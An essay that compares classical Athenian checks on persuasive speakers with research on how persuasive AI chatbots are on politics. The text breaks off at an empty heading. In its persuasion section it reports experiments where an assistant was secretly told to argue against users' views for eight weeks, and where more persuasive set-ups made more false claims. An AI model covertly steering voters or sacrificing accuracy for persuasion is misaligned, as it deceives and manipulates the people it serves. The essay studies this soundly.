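# Holding Persuasive Advisers Accountable in a Democracy: Athenian Institutions and Political AI

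## How Athens took decisions and who advised it

Classical Athens was a direct democracy. From the reforms of Cleisthenes in 508/7 BCE until the city's defeat by Macedon in 322, apart from two short periods of oligarchy, adult male citizens listened to speeches and then voted in person on war, treaties, public money and honours. Women, slaves and foreign residents were excluded. Any citizen could speak and advise the rest, and over time the Athenians built procedures for vetting, contradicting and punishing the men who did. Those procedures are newly relevant because AI systems now discuss politics with very large numbers of people. Like an Athenian speaker, such a system gives advice without holding an office from which voters could remove it.

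Historians know the Athenian system best in its fourth-century form. Athens lost the Peloponnesian War to Sparta in 404, overthrew a Spartan-backed oligarchy the next year, and then revised its laws and institutions.

### The Assembly, the Council and the popular courts

The Assembly was the open meeting of citizens aged twenty and over. It gathered on the Pnyx, a hillside west of the Acropolis, which held at most 6,000 people in the fourth century. Saxonhouse (2013), in *Athenian Democracy*, puts that at a third or a quarter of those entitled to attend. The Assembly met forty times a year, four times in each of the ten parts of the civic year, according to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a description of the city's government from the 320s attributed to Aristotle but possibly written by a pupil. Hansen (1984), in *The Number of Rhetores in the Athenian Ecclesia, 355-322 B.C.*, thinks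 there were only thirty meetings a year before about 350. Other scholars think there were already forty in the fifth century, plus emergency meetings.

Citizens voted by show of hands, and a simple majority won. According to Lyttkens, Tridimas and Lindgren (2018), in *Making direct democracy work*, the presiding officials judged by eye which side had more votes, without counting. After 403 the Assembly passed only decrees, which were particular decisions, while separate boards of citizens made the laws, which were general and permanent.

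The Council prepared the Assembly's business. Its 500 members, all over thirty, were chosen by lot for one year, fifty from each of the ten tribes into which Athens divided its citizens. Nobody could serve more than twice. The Council met every day except holidays, and each tribe's fifty took a turn at convening meetings and writing the agenda. The Assembly could lawfully vote only on matters the Council had already considered, which the Council could send with a definite recommendation or as an open question. Two of the Assembly's four meetings in each part of the year had to cover three items on religion, three on heralds and embassies, and three on other matters. Hansen takes these nine as a minimum and infers at least nine decrees per meeting. Since a meeting lasted about half a day, most items must have passed quickly.

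A popular court was a panel of hundreds of citizens over thirty who heard a case in one day and voted without a judge to direct them. Each year a lottery produced a pool of 6,000 sworn jurors. On a court day, a second lottery chose jurors from those who turned up to serve, and a third assigned each man to a courtroom, so nobody could know in advance which jurors to bribe. Most panels had 500 members, but the most serious public cases went before 1,000 or 1,500. According to Aristotle, each juror received two bronze tokens, one with a hollow stem for the prosecutor and one with a solid stem for the defendant, and covered the ends with his fingers as he dropped one into the urn whose tokens were counted. A tie meant acquittal. Neither voters nor jurors had to answer to anyone for how they voted.

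The state paid citizens to attend the Assembly, the Council and the courts. In the 320s a citizen received a drachma (six obols) for an ordinary Assembly meeting and nine obols for the principal one; a councillor received five obols a day and a juror three. Wages had by then risen to roughly one and a half to two and a half drachmas a day, so jury pay had become poor compensation for a working man. The Athenians considered selection by lot democratic and thought election favoured the elite, and they kept election for a few posts, above all those of the ten generals.

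The courts could overturn the Assembly's decisions, and historians disagree about what that meant. On the traditional view, a court was the demos, the ruling citizen body, sitting in another form. A court that annulled a decree was therefore the demos changing its mind, as the Assembly did when it voted to execute all the citizens of Mytilene, a rebellious ally, and at its next meeting spared everyone except those responsible for the revolt. Hansen (2010) rejects this view in *The Concepts of Demos, Ekklesia, and Dikasterion in Classical Athens*. He points out that the Athenian democrats called the Assembly the demos but never used the word for a court, and concludes that a court was a separate body with power over the Assembly's decisions. He quotes a colleague's remark that practically every later scholar has rejected this conclusion, though hardly any two agree on why.

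### The speakers

A debate in the Assembly opened with a herald asking who wished to speak. In law, anyone who answered or moved a proposal was a *rhetor*, or speaker. Hansen (1983) explains in *The Athenian 'Politicians', 403-322 B.C.* that this role lasted only for the day. The speaker wore a crown on the platform, and once he stepped down he was constitutionally an ordinary citizen again. In everyday speech, though, Athenians used the word only for the few men who regularly spoke or made proposals.

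Hansen thinks "politician" is the wrong translation for these men because they were unelected volunteers who belonged to no party and made proposals for others to decide on. They also could not lawfully earn a living from politics, although the Athenians often overlooked "gifts" to a leader until he fell out of favour, when he might be executed for accepting them.

The difference between the two meanings of *rhetor* mattered in court. The Assembly once elected Euxenippos to sleep in the sanctuary of a healing god and report what the god had shown him. After he told the Assembly his dream, another citizen suspected foul play, and Euxenippos was impeached under a clause about speakers who took money to give the people bad advice. His advocate Hypereides argued that the clause could not apply because Euxenippos was a private person and not a *rhetor*, although by the letter of the law he plainly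 was one.

In the fifth century the leading speakers, including Pericles, were usually also generals, and so held elected office. Later, fewer men did both. Of the 77 generals known from 403 to 322, Hansen finds only eleven or twelve who also spoke or proposed decrees in the Assembly. So by the 350s the men with the most influence over policy commonly held no office.

Nobody can directly count the citizens who proposed decrees. Hansen starts from an estimate of some 13,000 decrees between 355 and 322, of which the surviving evidence names the proposers of 181, a total of 82 men. New finds keep adding names. In inscriptions published since the 1870s, about half the decrees with a legible proposer named a man whom no other source had recorded as one. Hansen also reckons that about half of all decrees began as drafts in the Council. If only 25 to 50 councillors a year proposed those drafts,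 then between 700 and 1,400 different citizens did so over the 34 years, allowing for men who served twice. A leader such as Demosthenes probably proposed several hundred decrees in his career. There can have been only ten or twenty such men, because more would leave too few decrees for the hundreds of occasional proposers.

The figure of 25 to 50 councillors is a guess, and the rest of the estimate depends on it. Still, it seems right that many citizens put forward a motion once or twice in their lives, often on something routine, and that perhaps twenty men at any one time did most of the talking. A large body of other citizens only listened and voted. Archaeologists have recovered bronze tickets that jurors used in the lotteries, and 65 of the owners' names can be read or restored. None of the 65 is recorded elsewhere as a speaker, a general or an envoy.

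### Why an equal vote depended on a few persuaders

A citizen on the Pnyx had one vote among thousands and nine or more questions to settle before he went home. He had no party to guide him and little chance to study the questions beforehand. Much of what he knew about a foreign king's intentions or the state of the treasury came from the speeches he heard before voting by show of hands. Speaking well therefore gave a citizen far more influence than his vote did, but some citizens were better at it than others. In *The Dangerous Game of Persuasion*, Brown (2024) describes the market that grew up in the fifth century, when ambitious young men with money bought lessons in rhetoric, some of them from travelling foreign teachers.

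The Athenians had mixed feelings about persuasion. They worshipped Persuasion as a goddess, sacrificed to her every year and reserved a seat in the theatre for her priest. They also laughed at Aristophanes' *Clouds*, in which a son comes home from lessons in argument ready to prove that he may justly beat his father. Plato captured both sides of persuasion when he had the teacher Gorgias praise it as the source of a man's own freedom and of his rule over others. Citizens who are persuaded to support a proposal agree to it freely, but the man who persuaded them still gets his way.

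The Athenian people had more influence over decisions than Brown allows in concluding that politics reflected the will of the most persuasive and not that of the people. A speaker could lose to rivals who addressed the same crowd on the same day. His audience also knew a good deal about government. Lyttkens and colleagues cite an estimate that half of all citizens over thirty served on the Council at least once. But voters could not check on the spot whether a speaker was lying or taking somebody's money. The Athenians understood that deceptive advice could ruin the city, and most of their procedures make sense as attempts to deal with that weakness.

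### The sources and their slant

Most of the evidence for those procedures comes from people with a stake in the outcome. The richest material is the speeches that Demosthenes, Aeschines, Hypereides and others wrote for the courts. These are advocacy, often with the other side's reply lost, and charges of bribery and treason are common in them. They are good evidence of what a jury would accept as reasonable to say about speakers, but much weaker evidence that a particular speaker took a bribe. They are also unevenly spread over time. Hansen notes a gap in the political speeches between about 380 and 355, and none survive from after 322.

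Thucydides and Xenophon wrote the main histories of the period. Both were Athenians who spent years in exile, and both were critical of the democracy as it stood. Thucydides thought large crowds of voters made bad decisions without an exceptional leader, and he chose which debates to include with this in mind. Critics of the democracy can be recognised even by their vocabulary. Hansen shows that *demos* means the whole citizen body in inscriptions and speeches, while philosophers and historians often use it for the poor. Apart from references to the civil war of 404/3, he found only one speech that uses the word to mean the poor, and there the speaker attributes that usage to snobbish opponents.

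Aristotle is calmer in tone but still critical. He writes that fifth-century Athens was "misled by the demagogues" into grave mistakes over its empire. Yet he does not simply oppose popular rule. He approves of the transfer of the Council's judicial powers to the people, arguing that small bodies are easier to corrupt than large ones.

Inscriptions have no such literary purpose, but the Athenians carved only some of their decrees and favoured those that conferred honours. Of the 77 decrees from 355 to 322 whose proposer and subject are both legible, 54 confer honours or citizenship. From all sources combined, historians know of fewer than 4% of the decrees the Assembly passed in those years. Of Demosthenes' 39 known decrees, 38 come from texts and one from stone, because so much literature is about him. Scandals and disasters were much more likely to leave a trace than dull, sensible decisions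 that nobody challenged, and any verdict on whether the Athenian controls worked has to allow for that.

### What accountability means

Someone is accountable when he must give an account of what he did, someone else judges it, and a sanction can follow. An Athenian official was accountable in this sense because he had to hand in his accounts at the end of his term, and a court could judge them and punish him.

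Regular speakers were harder to hold accountable. Lyttkens and colleagues observe that the most effective sanction in a modern democracy is to vote a party out. Athens had no such parties, and speakers as such held no office they could be voted out of. A man who lost a vote could come back and propose the same thing again. Speakers faced no automatic scrutiny before addressing the Assembly and no audit afterwards. A speaker had to account for himself only if another citizen prosecuted him, which happened often. Hansen counts more than a hundred known prosecutions of speakers under various procedures, compared with only about ten that grew out of audits, although about 1,200 officials were audited every year. The surviving texts cover famous speakers far more fully than market inspectors, which must inflate the contrast but probably does not account for all of it.

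| When | Procedure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Scrutiny (*dokimasia*) | Tested whether a person was fit for a role; a citizen could invoke one version against a speaker |
| Before | Preliminary debate in the Council | Kept a question from a lawful vote until the Council had considered it |
| During | Open invitation to speak | Let any citizen oppose a proposal before the same audience |
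| During | Rules of order and, in court, the water clock | Restrained unruly speakers and limited each side's time in a trial |
| After | Indictment for an unlawful proposal (*graphe paranomon*) | Put the mover of a decree on trial and could annul the decree |
| After | Audit (*euthyna*) | Examined an official's money and conduct at the end of a term |
| After | Impeachment (*eisangelia*) | Prosecuted treason and the taking of bribes to give bad advice |
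| After | Ostracism | Sent one citizen away for ten years with no charge or trial |

Ostracism fits the scheme loosely, since it required no particular piece of advice and asked nobody for an account.

### Three kinds of AI adviser

"Political AI" covers systems with different jobs, and a control that suits one may be useless for another. A campaign's persuasion bot is a system that a party, candidate or interest group uses to change people's opinions or votes. It most resembles the Athenian speaker with a cause, except that it can hold a separate conversation with each voter, which no rival hears. A general assistant is a chatbot that people use for many purposes, sometimes including questions about a candidate, a tax or a war. It may have no campaign behind it, and any effect it has on opinion may be unintended. A deliberation tool summarises what participants in a public discussion have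 said, or drafts statements on which they might agree. It may never argue for a position, and its influence lies in selecting what to include and wording the choice, which in Athens was largely the Council's work.

Each of these systems has a developer (the company that builds it) and a deployer (the campaign, agency or firm that uses it). Sometimes one company is both, but with a persuasion bot they will often be different organisations, and the voter talking to the bot may not know the name of either.

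## How persuasive AI systems are on political questions

Researchers can estimate how much a chatbot changes political opinions by having some people talk with one that tries to persuade them, then comparing them with people who had no such conversation. There is no comparable evidence of how many votes a speech by Demosthenes changed. In experiments with tens of thousands of people, the conversations shifted opinions more than campaign advertisements do, at least for a while. Their effect on an election also depends on how many voters ever have such a conversation, and the best evidence on that points to much smaller effects.

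### How a persuasion experiment works

In the usual design, participants read a statement about a policy and rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to two groups. One group talks to an AI system instructed to argue for the statement, while the control group usually chats with an AI about something unpolitical. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the first finishes at 52 and the control group at 42. The effect is ten percentage points, because two points of the first group's twelve-point rise also occurred in the control group, which heard no argument.

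A ten-point effect may come from most people agreeing with the statement slightly more, so it does not mean that one voter in ten changed sides. Some researchers therefore count how many people support a policy at the end, which is closer to a vote. Nearly all of them pay their participants, so they measure the effect of a persuasive conversation on people who have agreed to have one.

### What makes a system persuasive

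The largest set of these experiments tested what makes some AI systems more persuasive than others. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, the systems behind chatbots, about one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. The conversations moved agreement by 9.4 points on average across set-ups. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

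Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Using ten times more computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could make a bigger difference. For example, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, equal in size and released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also did their own post-training, using 56,283 conversations from earlier in the project to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change a listener's view. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies, the second model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This added 2.3 points on average to openly available models. It raised one small model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive system. So a campaign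 does not need a leading AI company's permission to get a strong persuader, and safeguards that apply only to those companies' own products would not cover it.

The instructions given to a model also affected how persuasive it was. Simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling it to supply facts and evidence raised that to 10.6. Two techniques that campaigners regard well did worse than the plain instruction. One recasts an argument in terms of the listener's moral values. In the other, "deep canvassing", the persuader listens without judgment and draws out personal experience.

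Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions trained them on details such as age, gender and party. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. This undercuts the common fear that political AI will find the one argument that works on each voter, since a system that knew nothing about the voter would be nearly as persuasive.

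### Persuasion and accuracy

If facts and evidence persuade, it matters whether they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims passed as accurate. The trouble was that several of the changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate:

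| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | Up 3.5 points | Accurate claims down about 12.5 points |
| Newer GPT-4o told to use facts and evidence | Up | 62% of claims accurate, against 78% under other instructions |
| Second model choosing the replies (open models) | Up 2.3 points | Accurate claims down 2.2 points |

In the set-ups that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the effect reached 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

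The false claims do not seem to have made the systems more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more convincing. A likelier explanation is that a system pushed to make many claims quickly gets more of them wrong. Training open models to imitate successful conversations raised their share of accurate claims by almost five percentage points and left their persuasiveness unchanged. A developer could therefore require a political AI system to be accurate without necessarily making it useless to whoever deploys it.

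Listeners cannot be relied on to make that demand themselves. In later experiments, described below, participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims left people feeling they had learned a lot just as often as true ones did. Unlike a citizen on the Pnyx, a chatbot user could look things up before voting, but the people in these experiments do not seem to have noticed when they needed to.

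### Contests with skilled human persuaders

The 2025 results did not show whether a skilled human could be as persuasive as AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in 18,978 text conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026, first published in June and since extended). The topics were ten British policy proposals, and participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. Leading models from four companies took part, all instructed to use facts and evidence.

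| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The experts had an incentive to try hard, because every group except the ordinary members of the public competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research on them. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against it and saw what it would have written at any point in their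 old conversations. They improved by one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was reliably above the AI's average.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters appears to come mostly from volume. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and its lead vanished when the researchers held it to human speed and message length. Across all the groups, human and machine, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. I would not assume this holds for every AI model, though. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused the 2025 instruction to supply information and found that it made some models slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13.

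The format of the contests favored the AI, because everyone typed to a stranger and nobody could paste in prepared text. A politician whom voters know and trust might do much better speaking aloud to a crowd. The great Athenian speakers were persuaders of this kind.

In a final contest, participants talked with the AI or a canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

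In September 2026 the researchers surveyed their participants again. Among those who responded, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. A campaign would therefore want to hold its conversations shortly before the vote, when opponents have the least time to respond.

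A 2025 experiment found a chatbot no more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement, but newer models have since done better. Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3, and all four models tested were more persuasive than the advertisement.

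### From opinions to actions

Changing people's minds is of limited use to a campaign unless they also act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to act, using eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

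The set-ups that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects showed no reliable relation across the conditions of each experiment. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16 points. The best approach for getting signatures raised the rate by nearly 24 points. It let the model mix all the techniques, including asking people to plan exactly when and how they would act.

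Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Existing supporters may be more valuable to a campaign, because it can get them to act without changing their minds. A regulator who looks only for changed opinions could therefore miss much of what a campaign bot achieves. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and these experiments do not establish that an AI could get people to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home.

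### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these studies the researchers arranged the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it quietly favors one side. They built an assistant with web search, voice and image features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the assistant, 3,160 people entered the experiment itself.

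One group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. A second group used the same assistant without those instructions. The third group also used the assistant without the instructions, but at the end of the eight weeks each member had one conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.

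The researchers measured changes in opinion in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers are spread. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a referendum on the survey's question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of the vote. The hidden campaign would have shifted 1%, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

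The hidden campaign failed partly because the assistant brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered basic income.

The arguments also had little effect on users who received at least one, an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose habits gave the assistant more chances to make them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as others but were no more persuaded. The effect was probably small because a remark slipped into a conversation about something else is a weak form of persuasion. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open debate. Some users also sensed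 the attempt to persuade them. Users of the persuasive assistant rated it as more biased than users of the ordinary assistant rated theirs, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

This is the best evidence so far on hidden persuasion by a general assistant, but it covers a single issue on which few Americans hold firm views. The researchers chose that issue because opinions on it should be easy to change, and they paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. Both choices should have made persuasion easier than in real life, so a hidden campaign on abortion or a presidential candidate might be even less effective. Other features of the study should have made persuasion harder. The instructions were deliberately restrained, participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers did not specially train the model, although such training had made models considerably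 more persuasive in the 2025 experiments. The assistant also pushed only one position on one policy. A slant across many subjects over several years could still have a larger effect, although it would also give outside auditors more chances to find it.

### Why exposure is the bottleneck

An Athenian speaker addressed citizens who had already gathered for the Assembly and who voted the same day, before the effect of a speech could fade. A campaign with a chatbot must first persuade people to talk to it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and point out that most AI experiments measure only the second.

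To measure the first, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.88%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

A simple calculation shows what this does to a large laboratory effect. Votes gained are roughly the number of people invited, times the share who talk, times the immediate effect, times the share of that effect that lasts until polling day. Imagine a referendum with a million voters, all of whom see an invitation to chat. The example assumes that:

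- 0.88% of them accept, as on Meta;
- the conversation raises support by 20 percentage points, as in the 2026 immigration experiment;
- 40% of that effect survives for a month, until the vote;
- those who accept respond as paid participants do, and all of them vote.

About 8,800 people would then have the conversation. It would persuade about 1,760 of them to support the campaign, and about 700 would still support it on polling day. That is 0.07% of the vote, or at most 0.14 percentage points on the margin between the two sides. If all million voters had the conversation, the campaign would gain 80,000 votes, or 8%, under the same assumptions. To gain one percentage point of the vote, it would need one voter in eight to talk to its chatbot.

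Chen and colleagues made a similar estimate for the United States, using the lasting effect they had measured for a less persuasive model from October 2024. They estimated that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would yield about 57,000 votes. Each vote won by chatbot would cost between $48 and $74, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertising. I doubt that the chatbot is cheaper, because they assumed that it would keep all of its effect in real life and that video advertising would keep only 1%. That was the lowest answer from twelve experts they had asked how much of an advertisement's laboratory effect would survive in real life. With the median answer of 14%, video advertising would cost about $7 a vote.

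### The sceptics' case

Some researchers think fears about AI and elections are badly overblown. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. In a separate essay, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon expects this to continue because deeply held political views are hard to shift, attention is scarce, and people discount information from sources they distrust. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments, parties and the news media will erode public trust in them.

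Voters' attitudes to being approached by a machine may be a further obstacle. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) argues that if people dislike being approached this way, many will never start the conversation, however persuasive it would have been. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion, so those who do start may resist more if they know the system is meant to persuade them.

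The sceptics are right that a large effect in a paid experiment does not predict an election result, and the Velez experiment has strengthened their case considerably. But their evidence dates from 2024. Models have since improved, as the comparison with advertisements shows, and campaigns have begun to work on the exposure problem. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns used AI agents to text voters in the 2026 midterms. These agents can hold thousands of conversations a day, and some of them try to change voters' minds. Voters don't have to click on anything to receive a text, so more people may reply than answered the Meta advertisement, and the 0.88% in the worked example should not be treated as fixed.

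Voters also ask chatbots for political advice. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described people using chatbots to research their ballots and choose candidates. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and sometimes recommending candidates. When a voter asks for advice, the assistant does not have to wait for an opening or make its argument without being noticed, both of which the assistant in the Velez experiment struggled to do.

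So far, these requests are a small part of what people do with AI. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data the AI company Anthropic released on the use of its chatbot, Claude, in April and May 2026, found that about half a percent of American conversations were about politics. Only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. The political share rose by about a fifth in states that held primaries in May. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September.

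A small share of a very large number can still be a lot of voters, but it matters just as much which voters they are. Velez and his colleagues expect people who bring up politics with a chatbot to be unusually engaged, and therefore hard to persuade. That seems right for a presidential race but less likely for a county council seat or an obscure ballot measure, where even an engaged voter may not already have an opinion and may hear from nobody except the chatbot.

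## Vetting advisers before they speak

Athenian officials had to pass a scrutiny (*dokimasia*) before taking office, while a speaker faced one only if another citizen challenged his fitness to speak. In *The Athenian Procedure(s) of Dokimasia*, Todd thinks these hearings may have shared little more than a name, so using one to explain the other is risky.

### The scrutiny of officials

The fullest description of this vetting, in the *Constitution of the Athenians*, concerns the nine archons, senior officials chosen by lot. The Council examined each archon first, and then a popular court did. Only a court examined most other officials, while the outgoing Council examined its successors.

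The presiding official asked the candidate who his parents and grandfathers were, and which deme, or local district, the family belonged to. He asked where the family had its shrines and tombs, and whether the candidate treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had done his military service. The candidate called witnesses to confirm his answers. The official then asked, "Does anyone wish to accuse this man?" If someone did, the candidate replied to the accusation, and the Council or court voted.

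If nobody accused a candidate, a single juror used to cast a token vote. The Athenians later made every juror vote, so that a dishonest candidate who had got rid of his accusers could still be rejected. A rejected candidate seems to have lost only the post.

None of the set questions tested whether a man could do the job. Todd reads them as describing what made someone a citizen: his birth, his duty to his parents and his service as a soldier. Accusers could raise a much broader range of matters. In the surviving speeches, which Lysias wrote in the twenty years or so after the civil war of 404/3, the speakers say far more about which side the candidate had taken in the war than about tombs or taxes.

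That was awkward because an amnesty had forbidden citizens to hold the war against one another. Todd once considered the political use of the scrutiny an abuse, but he now suspects that nobody in 403 BC had worked out whether the amnesty prohibited it. He compares the scrutiny to the United States Senate's hearings on Supreme Court nominees, which have become far more ideological since 1987 although the constitutional clause behind them has not changed.

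### How a citizen challenged a speaker

Nearly everything known about the scrutiny of speakers comes from one speech, Aeschines' prosecution of a politician called Timarchus. According to Aeschines, a man could not address the Assembly if he had mistreated his parents, shirked military service, shown cowardice in battle, prostituted himself, lived off a lover, or squandered his inheritance.

An adult citizen could legally sell sex, and the city taxed prostitution. He broke the law only if he later took an active part in politics. Fisher (2001), in *Against Timarchos*, a translation of the speech with a commentary, connects this to the Athenian principle that citizens should live as they pleased. The city held a man's private life to a higher standard only if he sought political influence.

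Any citizen could bring a challenge, but the challenger was usually an enemy or a political rival. He announced the challenge in public, as Aeschines did at a meeting of the Assembly, and the case then went to a popular court. In other public prosecutions, an accuser who dropped his case or won less than a fifth of the votes faced a penalty, and Todd thinks the same probably applied here.

A speaker who lost his case faced a far harsher penalty than a rejected official did, the permanent loss of his rights as a citizen (*atimia*). He could no longer speak in the Assembly, hold office, bring a lawsuit, or enter the temples or the main square.

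### The trial of Timarchus

In the summer of 346 Demosthenes and Timarchus were prosecuting Aeschines for taking bribes from Philip II of Macedon, to whom he had been sent as an envoy. Aeschines responded by challenging Timarchus's right to take part in public life. If Aeschines won, Timarchus could no longer prosecute anyone.

Timarchus was about 45 and had served twice on the Council, inspected mercenary troops and, according to Aeschines, proposed more than a hundred decrees. Nobody had challenged his fitness before. The main charges concerned his youth, when a series of men had supposedly kept him for sex. Aeschines also accused him of squandering his father's estate.

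Aeschines had no reliable witness to the sexual charges against Timarchus. He drafted a statement for Misgolas, one of the alleged lovers, to confirm on oath, but left out what the two men were supposed to have done. He relied instead on what everybody supposedly knew, arguing that Rumour was a goddess and that it would be impious to disbelieve her. He told the jurors that people called Timarchus "the whore", and that a comic actor had recently got a laugh with a line about "big Timarchian whores". He reminded them of Timarchus half naked on the speaker's platform, his body ruined by drink. Fisher thinks Aeschines probably did not invent the nickname, but that many jurors may never have heard it, or may have forgotten it, until he made it sound familiar.

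The jurors could have caught Aeschines out on at least one point. He said that he and Misgolas were both 45 and that Timarchus was younger, which made it easier to believe that Misgolas had once kept Timarchus. But he also mentioned that Timarchus had sat on the Council in 361/0. Councillors had to be at least 30, so Timarchus must have been at least 45 by the time of the trial. Fisher concludes that Aeschines lied about the ages and took the risk that nobody would work it out.

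Aeschines also warned the jurors that Demosthenes would try to turn the case into a debate about Philip, and told them not to allow it. Fisher believes that Demosthenes did speak for the defence. The jury convicted Timarchus, probably early in 345, which ended his political career. Demosthenes continued prosecuting Aeschines, but the case did not reach court until 343, when the jury acquitted Aeschines by thirty votes.

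The verdict surprised people at the time. Demosthenes later complained that there had been no witnesses, and attributed the verdict to the jury's fear for the morals of the young. Fisher largely accepts that explanation. Athenians were afraid of Philip and uneasy about their own city. In the same year, every deme was checking its list of members for people who had no right to be citizens. Fisher adds that some jurors may have cared more about the squandered estate, or about Aeschines' claims that Timarchus had been corrupt in office.

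Few such cases are known. Aristophanes mentions one that the politician Cleon apparently won in the fifth century. Aristophon, another politician, reportedly threatened an opponent with the procedure, and the opponent stopped attacking him. Successful threats like this did not lead to trials, so the procedure may have silenced more speakers than the record of trials suggests.

### Does private vice predict bad advice?

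Aeschines argued that a man who had betrayed his family, squandered his inheritance and sold his body would betray the city as well. The argument assumes that character lasts for decades and carries over from private life into politics. It had some appeal because citizens who could not check what a speaker told them about Philip could at least consider the speaker's character, and a man who had sold himself when he was young might now take bribes.

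But Timarchus had been in politics for at least fifteen years. If his conduct as a youth had made him a bad adviser, the harm should have been visible in his hundred decrees, and Aeschines could have gone through them. Aeschines did accuse him of corruption in office. Good evidence of that would have been a better reason to distrust Timarchus than anything he did as a teenager, and without it the prediction had no support.

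The jury removed Timarchus, an opponent of Philip, without considering whether his advice was good. According to Demosthenes, he had recently proposed the death penalty for anyone who shipped arms to Philip. Philip defeated Athens in battle eight years later, and historians can argue about whether the city should have resisted him.

The four grounds would also have missed the adviser the Athenians feared most, one who took bribes. A dutiful son with a good war record and his inheritance intact could still be corrupt. Aeschines, whom the city had decorated for bravery, was accused of taking bribes.

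### What scholars dispute

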